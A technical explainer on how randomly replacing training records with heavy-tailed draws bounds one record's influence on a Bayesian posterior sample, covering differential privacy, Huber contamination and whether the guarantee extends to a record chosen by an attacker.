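# Bounding the influence of single training records in learned models

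## Background: posterior samples, differential privacy and contaminated data

An influence bound is a mathematical limit on how far a learned model can move when a single record in its training set changes. A record is one entry in that set, such as a patient's row in a table or a labelled photograph. For a language model, it can be a token sequence, a document or everything that one user wrote. Statisticians have wanted such limits since the 1960s, because one mistyped number can badly distort an average. Privacy researchers want them because a model that barely changes in response to one person's record cannot reveal much about that person. The limits also matter for security, because anyone who can edit a web page or contribute to a shared dataset can create a poisoned record, which is one that an attacker inserts, alters, deletes or duplicates to change the learned model.

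Hu, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Guarantees in Posterior Sampling under Contamination*, randomly replace some records with draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, which fairly often produces values far from its centre, and fit a model that allows for the replacement. They prove that a single record in a large dataset can then change the result only slightly, except with a very small probability. That probability applies only to records that arise at random, so it does not cover a record chosen by an attacker.

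### From records to a posterior sample

Bayesian statistics describes a model by a parameter θ, a number or a list of numbers, and treats θ as uncertain. The likelihood f(x; θ) gives the probability density of a record x if θ were the true value. The prior π₀(θ) spreads weight over the possible values before any data arrive. For a dataset D of independent records x₁, …, xₙ, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of θ in the light of the data:

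π(θ | D) = π₀(θ) · f(x₁; θ) · f(x₂; θ) ⋯ f(xₙ; θ) / C

The constant C is the integral of the numerator over all θ, and it makes the total probability one. Each record contributes one factor. A record has little effect on the posterior if its factor is nearly constant across plausible values of θ, but it can outweigh many others if the factor varies a millionfold.

A posterior sample is one parameter value drawn at random from the posterior and released as the learned model. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues studied this as a way to publish results from sensitive data in *Differential Privacy for Bayesian Inference through Posterior Sampling* (2017). In their protocol, a statistician computes the posterior, keeps it secret, draws a few values from it and answers all later questions from those values alone. The outsider asking the questions knows the likelihood and the prior and has unlimited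 computing power. The statistician adds no noise, because sampling from the posterior is already random.

### Differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbouring if they have equal size and differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets X and Z and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(A(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(Z) ∈ S) + δ

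For posterior sampling, S is a set of parameter values, such as all values above 5. The inequality also holds with X and Z swapped, so it limits a fall in probability as well as a rise.

The factor e^ε is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5. If δ is negligible, an outcome with a probability of 1% under Z has a probability under X of at most 1.1% when ε = 0.1 and at most 2.7% when ε = 1. When ε = 5 the bound is 148%, so it does not limit this outcome's probability. The term δ is added to the bound, so with δ = 0.00001, an outcome that cannot happen under Z may still happen under X in up to one in 100,000 runs.

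The definition is strong mostly because the inequality must hold for every dataset, including those nobody would ever collect, and for any value of the changed record. As Dimitrakakis and colleagues explain, this protects one record even from an attacker who knows all the others. The requirement also rules out releasing a deterministic answer that depends on the data, such as the exact posterior mean. Repeated releases weaken the protection because their values of ε and δ add, so ten posterior samples, each with ε = 0.1, have a combined ε of 1.

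Some authors instead call two datasets neighbours when one is the other with a single record added. Changing a record then takes a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under this definition (with δ = 0) gives only 2ε for a changed record. The two conventions are easy to confuse when comparing published numbers.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Nothing in the inequality mentions privacy, though. It limits the effect of one record on the learned model, whatever the reason for the change, and this is why people concerned with poisoning take an interest in it. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, find that the two aims align well but are not identical: differential privacy concerns worst-case changes to single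 records, while robustness to poisoning concerns restricted changes to groups of them. (A one-record guarantee does imply a weaker one for several records, known as group privacy.)

### An ordinary posterior can give one record unlimited influence

Suppose an analyst models 100 records as Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and gives μ the prior N(0, 1). The posterior is also Gaussian. Its mean is the sum of the records divided by 101, because the prior acts like one additional record with the value 0. Its variance is 1/101, so its standard deviation is about 0.1.

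Changing one record from 0 to 1,010 moves the posterior mean by 1,010/101 = 10, or about 100 posterior standard deviations. If the other 99 records sum to zero, the posterior is concentrated near 0 before the change and near 10 after it. The probability that a posterior sample exceeds 5 therefore rises from below 10^−550 to almost 1. To satisfy the inequality for this one pair of datasets, ε would have to exceed 1,260 unless δ were close to 1. Larger records would move the mean further (a record of 101,000 would move it by 1,000), so no finite ε with a δ below 1 covers all neighbouring pairs.

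Hu and colleagues make the point with the logarithm of the ratio of the two posterior densities. Write x and z for the two versions of the changed record and s for the sum of the 99 records that both datasets share. The shared records and the prior contribute the same factors to both posteriors. Those factors cancel, which leaves the two likelihood factors for x and z and a constant from the normalisation:

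log [π(μ | X) / π(μ | Z)] = (x − z)(μ − s/101) − (x² − z²)/202

This log ratio is linear in μ with slope x − z, so even changing a record from 0 to 1 produces an arbitrarily large ratio at extreme values of μ. The posterior gives those values almost no probability, so a small δ can absorb them. But the slope is also unbounded. With x = 1,010, z = 0 and s = 0, the log ratio is 5,050 at μ = 10, where the new posterior peaks, so no small δ can absorb it.

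Limiting the size of records does not always limit their influence on the posterior. Dimitrakakis and colleagues point to a coin-tossing model in which every record is 0 or 1 and θ is the probability of a 1. If θ = 0, any dataset that contains a 1 has probability zero. Suppose θ takes one of the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with equal prior weight, and all 100 records are 0. The posterior then puts all but about 2 parts in 10 billion of its mass on θ = 0. If one record is changed to 1, θ = 0 becomes impossible and nearly all the mass moves to 0.2. A record's influence depends on how strongly its likelihood can vary with θ, and its size matters only through its effect on that variation.

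### Contamination as a threat and as a tool

The statistician Peter Huber gave the classic description of data with stray records in 1964. He supposed that the records come from a mixture

(1 − η) F + η H

in which F is the distribution that the analyst has in mind and H is another distribution altogether. In Huber's original version, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), F is normal, the share η is a known constant and H is unknown. The analyst cannot tell which records came from H, or even exactly how many did: *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that η fixes only the expected number.

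Huber limited the influence of distant records. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so a record's influence is proportional to its distance. Huber kept the square for distances up to a threshold k and made the penalty grow linearly beyond it. A record at 1,010 then has no more influence than one at distance k. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimator when the density is normal in the middle and has heavier, exponential tails, so the tails of a likelihood were already linked to the influence of a record.

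Hu and colleagues take over Huber's mixture and reverse its purpose. In deliberate contamination the analyst replaces each record, with probability p, by a draw from a known density g whose tails are heavier than those of f. The analyst then fits the contaminated likelihood

k_p(x; θ) = (1 − p) f(x; θ) + p g(x)

With 100 records and p = 0.05, about five will be replacements. The density g is a safeguard, unlike Huber's H, which is an unknown source of contamination. Hu and colleagues treat both g and p as public knowledge, because otherwise the data might not be enough to determine θ. The protection comes from the second term, p g(x), which does not contain θ. For a record as remote as 1,010, f is extremely small at every θ that is plausible given the other records, so k_p is almost equal to p g(x) and barely changes with θ. Under the fitted model, the record is probably a replacement.

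### Random, oblivious and adaptive corruption

A proof may depend on how the bad records arose, which mixture formulas do not specify. Some bad records are random, with values that nobody chose to do harm, such as those produced by a faulty sensor, a tired typist, or an analyst who draws replacements from g.

An attacker chooses the corrupted records, and may or may not see the rest of the data first. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines both cases precisely. The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm and the distribution of the good records, but must choose the corrupted records, which may be coordinated with one another, before the good ones are drawn. The adaptive adversary sees all n records, then chooses a fraction η of them and replaces those with arbitrary values. Tampering with a dataset that is free to download is close to the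 adaptive case, while planting a web page before a crawl is usually closer to the oblivious one.

Work in robust statistics now often lets an adversary choose H in Huber's model, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) does, though this adversary cannot see the good records and can only add bad ones. Canonne and colleagues also require the bad records to be independent draws. "Robust under Huber contamination" can therefore mean robust to accidents or to a restricted form of attack, depending on the author.

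Canonne and colleagues found that seeing the data can help an attacker considerably when the task is to decide whether Gaussian data in d dimensions have mean zero or a mean of length at least α. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and when d is very large, the best possible test needs about dη³/α⁴ records if the adversary corrupts a fraction η of them without seeing the data (an oblivious adversary), and about dη²/α⁴ if the adversary sees the data first (an adaptive one). At η = 1%, the test needs about a hundred times as many records against the adaptive adversary. Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could partly defend against poisoning, although they also give evidence that the advantage disappears for tests that run in reasonable time. They also warn that the standard test, which checks whether the average of the data is too long, can fail because of one corrupted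 record even after the analyst has discarded the obvious outliers.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, are more sceptical of secrecy, concluding that hiding a dataset does not add much robustness. They show that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary with n records can withstand the corresponding adaptive adversary almost as well if it is run on a random subset of n records from a much larger dataset. The size of the larger dataset is polynomial in n, growing with the fourth power in their proof. This is compatible with the hundredfold gap, since a polynomial increase in dataset size can easily exceed a factor of a hundred. The required size also depends on how many different values a record can take. Where that number is infinite, *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) gives a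 class of distributions that an algorithm can learn despite oblivious additions but not despite adaptive ones.

All of these results compare one deliberate attacker with another, and they count the records that an algorithm needs when a fixed share is bad. They don't address the difference between random records and chosen ones, which the Gaussian example shows can be large. If both versions of the changed record are random draws from N(0, 1), they typically differ by about 1.4, which moves the posterior mean by about 0.14 of its standard deviation. A difference above 6, enough to move it by 0.6 standard deviations, occurs in roughly 2 of every 100,000 pairs, so the ordinary Gaussian posterior is very stable for random records. But an attacker can move the same posterior by 100 standard deviations by entering a record of 1,010, a value that a draw from N(0, 1) will never take in practice.

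Hu and colleagues prove a guarantee they call random differential privacy, which requires the privacy inequality to hold only with high probability over randomly drawn neighbouring datasets. Their method may protect against more than the theorem guarantees, because their contaminated likelihood flattens out for remote records, which the Gaussian likelihood never does. Does a bound proved for random records also hold for records chosen by an attacker? If not, which other bounded-influence arguments do limit an attacker?

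## The proof that random replacement of data bounds one record's influence

Hu and colleagues use the fact that the contaminated likelihood limits how strongly any record, however extreme, can favour one parameter value over another close by. This limit gets smaller as the two values get closer. As the dataset grows, nearly all the posterior probability gathers in a shrinking region around the true parameter, so only values close to each other matter. One record can therefore make only a small difference, which the proof converts into values of ε and δ.

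### The cap on a single record

The logarithm of a record's factor in Bayes' rule changes at some rate as θ moves. Call this rate the record's pull. (If θ has several components, the pull is a gradient, written ∇, and its length measures the strength.) Under the plain Gaussian model N(θ, 1) the pull is x − θ, which grows without limit as the record moves away. Under the contaminated likelihood it is

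∇ log k_p(x; θ) = (1 − p) ∇f(x; θ) / [(1 − p) f(x; θ) + p g(x)]

The term p g(x) does not contain θ, so differentiation removes it from the numerator, but it stays in the denominator. Deleting (1 − p) f from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, which gives the cap:

|∇ log k_p(x; θ)| ≤ ((1 − p)/p) · |∇f(x; θ)| / g(x)

The right-hand side is bounded over all x as long as g does not fall towards zero faster than ∇f does. A Gaussian f and a Cauchy g satisfy this condition because the gradient of the Gaussian density shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), while the standard Cauchy density, 1/(π(1 + x²)), shrinks only like 1/x². If the analyst instead drew the replacements from N(0, 1), f and g would coincide at θ = 0, and with p = 0.1 the pull there would be 0.9x, which grows without bound in magnitude.

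For the Gaussian model, the exact formula equals (x − θ) multiplied by (1 − p) f / k_p. By Bayes' rule, this multiplier is the probability, given θ, that the record is not a replacement. The table shows the result for a standard Cauchy g, p = 0.1 and θ = 0.

| Record x | Pull, plain Gaussian | Probability that x is genuine | Pull, contaminated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
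| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The pull peaks near 1.96 at x = 2.5 and falls to about 0.24 at x = 4, where the plain Gaussian gives 4. The record of 1,010 that moved the ordinary posterior by 100 standard deviations has almost no pull here. Moderately unusual records have the most influence because they are far enough out to pull hard but still plausible enough to count as genuine.

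The cap is much higher than the true peak. At θ = 0, the largest value of |∇f|/g is about 2.0, so the cap is 9 × 2.0, or about 18, while the true peak is 1.96. The gap comes from dropping the f term, which is the larger term in the denominator for most ordinary records. It widens as replacement becomes rarer, because the cap grows like 1/p. Reducing p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the true peak only to about 2.9 but raises the cap to about 197.

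The cap also depends on where g is centred. If the true mean is 10 and the Cauchy density is still centred on 0, the cap at p = 0.1 rises to about 840, although the actual peak is only about 3. Hu and colleagues centre g on the true parameter in their simulations with Gaussian data, but an analyst would have to estimate that parameter.

Replacement also helps with data that have no tails, such as yes-or-no outcomes. Hu and colleagues replace each such record, with probability p, by the toss of a fair coin, so a record of 1 has probability (1 − p)θ + p/2. In the earlier coin-tossing example, a single 1 among 100 records made θ = 0 impossible and moved nearly all the posterior mass to θ = 0.2. With p = 0.1, a 1 has probability 0.05 under θ = 0 and 0.23 under θ = 0.2. Changing one of 100 zeros to a 1 then multiplies the odds of θ = 0.2 against θ = 0 by about 5.7. Those odds were less than one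 in a billion before the change, so θ = 0 keeps nearly all the mass.

### From the cap to ε and δ

A cap on slope limits the total change only if θ cannot travel far. Write θ* for the true parameter, and compare each record's factor with its value there:

d(x; θ) = k_p(x; θ) / k_p(x; θ*)

Suppose θ stays within a distance ψ of θ*, and let T be the largest value that |∇f|/g takes for any x and any θ in that region. Then log d(x; θ) lies between −((1 − p)/p)Tψ and +((1 − p)/p)Tψ. For two records x and z, one of which may sit at the top of this range and the other at the bottom, the ratio d(x; θ)/d(z; θ) is therefore at most

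η = exp(2(1 − p)Tψ/p)

The concentration region A_n contains every θ whose contaminated density lies within Hellinger distance φ_n of the true one. The squared Hellinger distance between two densities is half the integral of (√density₁ − √density₂)², so it runs from 0 for identical densities to 1 for densities that do not overlap.

Proposition 1 then compares the posteriors for two neighbouring datasets, X with the record x and Z with z in its place. Take any set S of parameter values and split it into the part inside A_n and the part outside. Under X, the outside part cannot have more probability than everything outside A_n, and this becomes δ. For the inside part, exchanging x for z changes the product of likelihood factors by at most η. The exchange also changes the normalising constant C in Bayes' rule, by at most another factor of η and a small remainder r, which is the mass that Z leaves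 outside A_n divided by the total mass under X. Putting the pieces together gives

P(S | X) ≤ η(η + r) · P(S | Z) + P(outside A_n | X)

This is the privacy inequality with e^ε = η(η + r). If r is negligible, ε is 2 log η, which equals 4(1 − p)Tψ/p.

With 10,000 records from the Gaussian–Cauchy example and p = 0.1, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.011. If the posterior centres on the true mean and A_n extends four standard deviations to each side, then ψ = 0.045 and δ is about 0.00006. T is about 2.07 across this region, which gives ε ≈ 3.4. Using the actual peak pull instead of the cap would give ε ≈ 0.35. The plain Gaussian likelihood has no finite ε even across a region this narrow.

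### Five assumptions and Theorem 4

The calculation above assumes that the posterior is concentrated near the truth. Theorem 4 proves that this holds with high probability under five assumptions.

Assumption 1 limits the richness of the family of densities f. Hu and colleagues measure richness by the number of narrow brackets needed to enclose every density in the family, where a bracket is a pair of functions, one below a density and one above it. The number of brackets limits how quickly A_n can shrink, so φ_n must go to zero slowly enough that nφ_n² goes to infinity.

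Assumptions 2 and 3 require the prior to put enough weight close to the true parameter and exponentially little weight far from it. A Gaussian prior satisfies both. For priors with heavier, polynomial tails, such as the horseshoe prior, the proof must cover a range of parameters that grows exponentially with n. Hu and colleagues still expect a similar result to hold for many common likelihoods, including the Gaussian.

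Assumption 4, the tail condition on g, uses directional derivatives, so a density with a kink, such as the Laplace density, also qualifies. In regression, the analyst replaces only the outcomes, but a record's pull is proportional to the size of its explanatory variables. A heavy-tailed g for the outcomes does not remove this dependence, so Hu and colleagues also require a limit on the explanatory variables. They set it at 1 in their examples, though it could grow slowly with n.

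Assumption 5 is that different parameters produce distinguishable data. If θ is at least some fixed distance from θ*, its density must be at least some positive Hellinger distance from the true density. The proof can therefore convert the Hellinger radius φ_n into an ordinary distance ψ_n that also goes to zero.

An analyst needs to check the first three assumptions only for f. Mixing in g makes the densities more alike, so the contaminated family needs no more brackets than the original one, and parameters that were close under f stay close under the mixture.

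Under these assumptions, if the two datasets consist of independent draws from the contaminated likelihood at θ*, the privacy inequality holds for all sets S at once with

ε_n = a_n + log(δ_n + e^(a_n)), where a_n = 2(1 − p_n)T_nψ_n/p_n

δ_n = (4/c₃) · exp(−c₁nφ_n²/2)

except with a probability of at most

C₁ · exp(−c₅nφ_n²)

The subscript n marks quantities that change with the size of the dataset, and the c's and C₁ are positive constants. The last bound applies when nφ_n² is large enough. For smaller datasets, a factor that grows with (log φ_n)² replaces C₁.

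The formula for ε_n restates Proposition 1, with a_n in place of log η. The formula for δ_n comes from two bounds on the mass of parameter values, where each value's mass is its prior weight times the product of the factors d. With high probability over random data, the mass outside A_n is less than 2 exp(−c₁nφ_n²) and the total mass is more than (c₃/2) exp(−c₁nφ_n²/2). Dividing the first bound by the second gives δ_n. Hu and colleagues apply the first bound to Z as well as to X, which is valid because they assume z comes from the same distribution as every other record.

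The theorem also assumes an exact draw from the posterior. In practice, analysts usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms whose output distribution approaches the posterior step by step, and the remaining error adds to the privacy loss. Existing results can bound the added loss if the analyst knows how far the output distribution is from the posterior.

### What random differential privacy allows

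Hu and colleagues adapt a definition from *Random Differential Privacy* (Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2011). The definition assumes that the n records are independent draws from an unknown distribution. Replacing the last record with one more draw from the same distribution gives a neighbouring dataset. An algorithm satisfies random differential privacy with failure probability γ if, with probability at least 1 − γ over these n + 1 draws, the privacy inequality holds for all outcomes at once.

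Unlike δ, which allows for unlucky randomness in the algorithm, such as an unusual posterior sample, γ allows for unlucky data, for which the inequality may fail by any amount. Hall and colleagues also define a version with an additive term like δ, and require the term to fall faster than any inverse power of n. The exponential δ_n of Theorem 4 falls this fast in all the regression models that Hu and colleagues study.

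The relaxation can make a published histogram more accurate. Suppose an agency sorts 10,000 people into 50 cells and wants to publish the share in each. Ordinary differential privacy requires noise in every cell, including the empty ones, and Hall and colleagues prove that the worst-case total error must then grow in proportion to the number of cells. Their alternative adds no noise to empty cells, so the error grows only with the number of occupied ones. If people fall into only five of the 50 cells, the error is roughly a tenth as large.

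The output can still expose a person who is alone in a cell. Replacing that person's record with one that falls in another occupied cell changes the first cell's published value from the true share of 1/10,000 plus noise to exactly zero. No finite ε bounds the privacy loss for this pair of datasets. But at most 50 of the 10,001 records can be alone in a cell, so the chance that one of the two exchanged records is among them is at most about 2 × 50/10,001, or 1%. The method therefore satisfies random differential privacy with γ = 1%, and the failures affect people with rare characteristics.

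Hall and colleagues call their definition a "radical weakening" of differential privacy and do not propose it as a replacement. They point out that even γ = 0 does not restore the original guarantee, because the inequality could still fail for datasets with probability zero.

Theorem 4 is a result of this type because its proof needs random data at one step. The bound η covers every x and every z, including values that would never occur by chance, but the bounds on posterior mass can fail. Some datasets of n records would concentrate the posterior away from θ*, and the proof shows only that such datasets are improbable. Hu and colleagues also assume more about the records' distribution than Hall and colleagues, whose histogram guarantee holds whatever distribution the records come from. Theorem 4 requires the records to come from the fitted model, so the stated probabilities no longer apply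 if the genuine records do not follow f for any θ. Hu and colleagues leave such misspecified models to future work.

Hall and colleagues show that if an analyst releases the results of two different algorithms, the ε's and γ's of their guarantees both add. For repeated samples from one posterior, the γ's need not add, since the guarantee fails on the same datasets each time.

### Rates for regression, and the information lost

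For a fixed replaced share p, the bound ε_n shrinks because the radius ψ_n of the concentration region shrinks. The analyst would also like p to shrink, because every replacement destroys a genuine record. Theorem 4 allows both ε_n and p_n to shrink as long as ψ_n/p_n goes to zero, which means p_n must fall more slowly than ψ_n.

Hu and colleagues work out the rates for linear regression with unknown variance, logistic regression, regression with Cauchy errors, and quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its mean. In all these models φ_n and ψ_n can be of order n^(−1/q) for any q above 4. With p_n = n^(−1/2q), the ratio ψ_n/p_n is also of order n^(−1/2q), and therefore

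ε_n is of order n^(−1/2q), and δ_n is of order exp(−c₁n^(1−2/q)/2)

δ_n falls extremely fast and ε_n very slowly. Since q exceeds 4, the exponent 1/2q is less than 1/8, so halving ε_n takes more than 2⁸ = 256 times as many records. In ordinary regression the posterior narrows in proportion to n^(−1/2), much faster than the radius n^(−1/q) in the proof. Part of the slowness therefore belongs to the method of proof. Another part comes from the factor 1/p_n in the cap, which overstates the actual pull in the Gaussian example more and more as p_n falls.

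Theorem 5 concerns the accuracy of estimates. The Fisher information is the average squared pull of a record at the true parameter, and it determines how precisely θ can be estimated from a large dataset. With information I per record, the variance of a good estimate is about 1/(nI). Hu and colleagues prove that the information per record under the contaminated likelihood tends to the information under f as p_n goes to zero. Since k_p is at least (1 − p)f, the contaminated integrand never exceeds a fixed multiple of the original one, so a standard theorem allows the limit to be taken inside the integral.

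Hu and colleagues accordingly describe the method as fully private with no loss of information in the limit. At finite sample sizes, the loss can be considerable. In the Gaussian–Cauchy example, a plain Gaussian record has information 1, and numerical integration gives 0.79 for p = 0.1. About half of this loss comes from the discarded records, and the rest from the analyst not knowing which records are replacements. In the limiting case q = 4, the rule p_n = n^(−1/8) replaces 32% of 10,000 records and leaves information of only 0.46 per record. The replaced share falls to 10% at 100 million records and reaches 1%, with information of 0.97 per record, only at 10¹⁶ records.

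### Private for a trusted curator, but not for each person

It seems that people could replace records one at a time in their own data before handing it over. Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, distinguish the central model of privacy from the local one. In the central model, a trusted third party collects the raw data, analyses them and releases a private result. In the local model nobody is trusted, so the data are randomised before collection. A mechanism satisfies local differential privacy if, for any two values x and x′ that a person might hold, the probability of any randomised report differs by at most a factor e^ε, whatever reports came before it.

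Random replacement meets this requirement poorly. If a yes-or-no record is replaced by a fair coin flip with probability p, the report matches the truth with probability 1 − p/2 and differs from it with probability p/2, so the local ε is log((2 − p)/p). This is 1.1 for p = 0.5, 2.9 for p = 0.1 and 5.3 for p = 0.01, and grows without limit as p goes to zero. The result is worse for a continuous measurement, because the report equals the person's exact value with probability 1 − p, whereas someone with a different value would report that number with probability zero. No finite ε is enough on its own, and δ must be at least 1 − p, which is 0.9 for p = 0.1.

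As the dataset grows and p_n falls, the central bound improves but the local protection disappears. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they assume a trusted curator. The central guarantee relies on the other records. An outsider sees one posterior sample, to which each person contributed one of n factors, and each factor has less influence as n grows. This does not protect against someone who sees the records themselves.

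The central setting has a compensating advantage. Li and colleagues note that central methods can avoid setting a range for the mean in advance, whereas under local privacy no procedure can estimate a mean consistently if its possible range is unlimited, even with clean data. Theorem 4 is a central result that needs no limit on the observations or the parameter, except on the explanatory variables in regression.

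What the guarantee covers also depends on whether replacement counts as part of the algorithm. Hu and colleagues treat replacement as finished before the analysis begins, so their neighbouring datasets differ in one entry after replacement. If replacement is instead part of the algorithm, the analysis starts from two original datasets that differ in one entry. The same random choices can then replace the same entries in both, so at most one entry still differs. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy for the sampler therefore carries over to the whole procedure. Protection may improve, because replacement removes the differing entry with probability p, but Theorem 4 does not account for this.

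### How many records the theorem needs

Hu and colleagues give most of the constants, so we can work out when the theorem starts to apply. The failure probability depends on c₅, which is at most c₂ ≈ 0.0012. According to the proof, C₁ is at least 12. Bringing the failure probability below 1% therefore requires nφ_n² to be almost 6,000. For a Hellinger radius of 0.1, that means almost 600,000 records, which is a large but not unrealistic number.

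Assumption 1 is far more demanding. It requires

∫ √H(u) du ≤ c√n φ_n²

where u runs from φ_n²/2¹⁰ to φ_n, H(u) is the logarithm of the number of brackets of width u that the family needs, and c is about 2^(−13), or 1/8,000. One bracket of width u cannot enclose two densities that are further apart than u. A family that contains two densities more than φ_n apart therefore needs at least two brackets throughout this range, so H(u) is at least log 2, or 0.69. The left-hand side is then at least about 0.83φ_n, and the inequality can hold only if nφ_n² is at least 0.69/c², or about 46 million.

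For a Hellinger radius of 0.1, this means 4.6 billion records. In the Gaussian–Cauchy example with p = 0.1, that radius includes all means within about 0.32 of the true mean, although the posterior standard deviation with that many records would be less than 0.00002. The formula for ε_n gives about 30, which is no protection. Reducing ε_n to 1 at the same p would require more than two trillion records. Even this is an underestimate, because a realistic family needs many more than two brackets.

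Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem typically needs an "unrealistically large n", and they advise readers to treat it as an asymptotic result even though its formulas are stated for finite n. For practical use they estimate ε by simulation, and the estimates are far smaller at ordinary sample sizes. They also outline another proof, using a theorem from Ghosal and van der Vaart's 2017 book on Bayesian statistics, that could apply to much smaller datasets. Its failure probability would fall only like a power of n, whereas Theorem 4's falls exponentially.

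## Does the proof hold for a record chosen by an attacker?

Theorem 4 does not cover a record chosen by an attacker, because Hu and colleagues assume that both versions of the changed record are random draws from the fitted model. But only part of the proof uses this assumption. For a single chosen record, a limit on the size of its likelihood factor can replace the assumption if the other records are still random and a few other conditions hold.

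*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) warns that a guarantee based on assumptions about the data's distribution may fail for individual outliers or for abnormal datasets. An attacker who controls one record can create an outlier but cannot make the rest of the dataset abnormal.

### Where the proof uses randomness

Three of the five steps in the proof need random records.

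| Step | What it limits | Does it need random records? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | The difference between the two posteriors, given η and the mass outside A_n | No, it holds for any two neighbouring datasets |
| Cap on the likelihood factor | η, the effect of exchanging x for z inside A_n | No, it covers every x and z |
| Bound at moderate parameter values | The mass outside A_n, within a large bounded set that grows with n | Yes |
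| Bound at extreme parameter values | The mass outside that large set | Yes |
| Lower bound on the total mass | How small the normalising constant can be | Yes |

The bound at moderate parameter values relies on averages. If θ is at Hellinger distance h from the truth, log d(x; θ) is on average at most −0.75h² for a random record x. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities differs from its average, then keeps the product of the n factors below exp(−nφ_n²/12) with high probability at all moderate values outside A_n. A record chosen by an attacker need not behave like the average. The proof cuts off log d below at about −3.2 but has no upper cut-off, and an attacker would choose a record that makes log d large and positive.

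For extreme parameter values, the proof relies on the record x being random. Because k_p(x; θ) is a probability density, d(x; θ) averages exactly 1 over random x, so on average these values keep only the small mass the prior gave them. A record chosen by an attacker can multiply the mass at some of these values many times over.

The lower bound on the total mass is less vulnerable because most of that mass lies inside A_n, where the cap limits how much any record can reduce it.

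### Admitting one chosen record

Hu and colleagues do not treat this case, so what follows is an inference from their published proof, not a published theorem.

Let D be the n − 1 records that both datasets share, all of them random, and let the attacker choose z. The denominator of d(z; θ) is at least p g(z), so

d(z; θ) ≤ 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · f(z; θ)/g(z)

Let M be the largest value of the right-hand side over all z and θ. Adding z to D then multiplies the mass outside A_n by at most M. Inside A_n, log d lies within half of log η on either side of zero, so z reduces the mass there by at most a factor √η. Write o(D) for the posterior odds, given D alone, that θ lies outside A_n. With z added, the odds are at most

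δ′ = M · √η · o(D)

The same limit holds for x, and putting both into Proposition 1 gives

P(S | X) ≤ η(η + δ′) · P(S | Z) + δ′

As long as δ′ is small, ε is about 2 log η, as it was for random records. Letting the attacker choose the record increases only δ.

For logistic regression with fair-coin replacement, this effect is small. Since f is at most 1 and g is 1/2, the factor with p = 0.1 is at most 1 + 9 × 2 = 19. (The contaminated likelihood always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so in this model 19 already includes the √η.) Theorem 4's δ_n falls like exp(−nφ_n²/24), so nφ_n² must rise by about 71 to offset a factor of 19. That is negligible compared with the 46 million that Assumption 1 already requires. The effect is also modest at ordinary sample sizes. If the posterior for one parameter is roughly normal, a region of four standard deviations to each side leaves out a mass of 0.00006.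 Widening it to 4.65 standard deviations reduces that mass by a factor of 19 and raises ε by about 16%.

If the posterior given D is concentrated, the inequality holds for every x and z at once. The attacker may therefore know g and p and read all the other records before choosing z. In addition to the assumptions of Theorem 4, the argument needs four conditions:

- The n − 1 shared records are independent draws from the contaminated likelihood at θ*, even though the changed record is not.
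- M is finite, or the prior makes up for an infinite M.
- In regression, the attacker's explanatory variables obey the same limit as everyone else's.
- The analyst fixes g, p and the prior without using the attacker's record.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose an analyst centres g on the average of 100 records, and one of them is 1,000,000. The centre moves by 10,000, and g falls almost to zero at the genuine records, where it is supposed to be a safeguard.

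*Statistical Privacy* (2025) takes a similar middle position on privacy. Its adversary may know some entries exactly while the others stay random, and differential privacy is the extreme case where all entries but one are fixed. However, the adversary knows the fixed entries without having chosen them to do damage.

Hu and colleagues' simulations come close to the one-chosen-record setting. For each simulated dataset, their procedure sets aside one record and searches over all values of x and z for the pair that gives the largest ε. They used it to estimate the mean of normal data with a standard deviation of 8, confined to an interval of width 600, with p = n^(−1/8). The ε that covered 99% of 1,000 simulated datasets was 2.85 for 100 records, 0.94 for 1,000, 0.32 for 10,000 and 0.18 for 50,000. These values of ε account for a chosen record, but the accompanying δ of 1/(10n) does not, because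 the procedure measures the mass outside A_n on a dataset of random records. An attacker could raise that mass by up to the factor M√η.

### An unbounded mean needs a light-tailed prior

For a Gaussian model with an unbounded mean, M is infinite because the density f is always about 0.4 at θ = z, while g(z) shrinks towards zero as z grows. With a standard Cauchy g, p = 0.1 and a true mean of 0, a record of 1,010 multiplies the mass near θ = 1,010 by about 11.5 million. This increase is harmless if the prior and the other records have already made that mass negligible, so the argument can use an average over the prior instead of the maximum M.

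Let M(θ) be the largest factor that any z can achieve at θ. In the Gaussian–Cauchy example, it grows like θ². The prior average of M(θ) must be finite, and the part of this average that comes from extreme parameter values must fall exponentially, as Assumption 3 requires of the prior mass itself. A standard Gaussian prior meets both conditions, with an average of at most 45. In their regression simulations, Hu and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10 and draw replacements from a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tails are lighter than the Cauchy's. With one unknown mean, this combination gives an average of about a million, which is still small compared with the exponential fall in mass.

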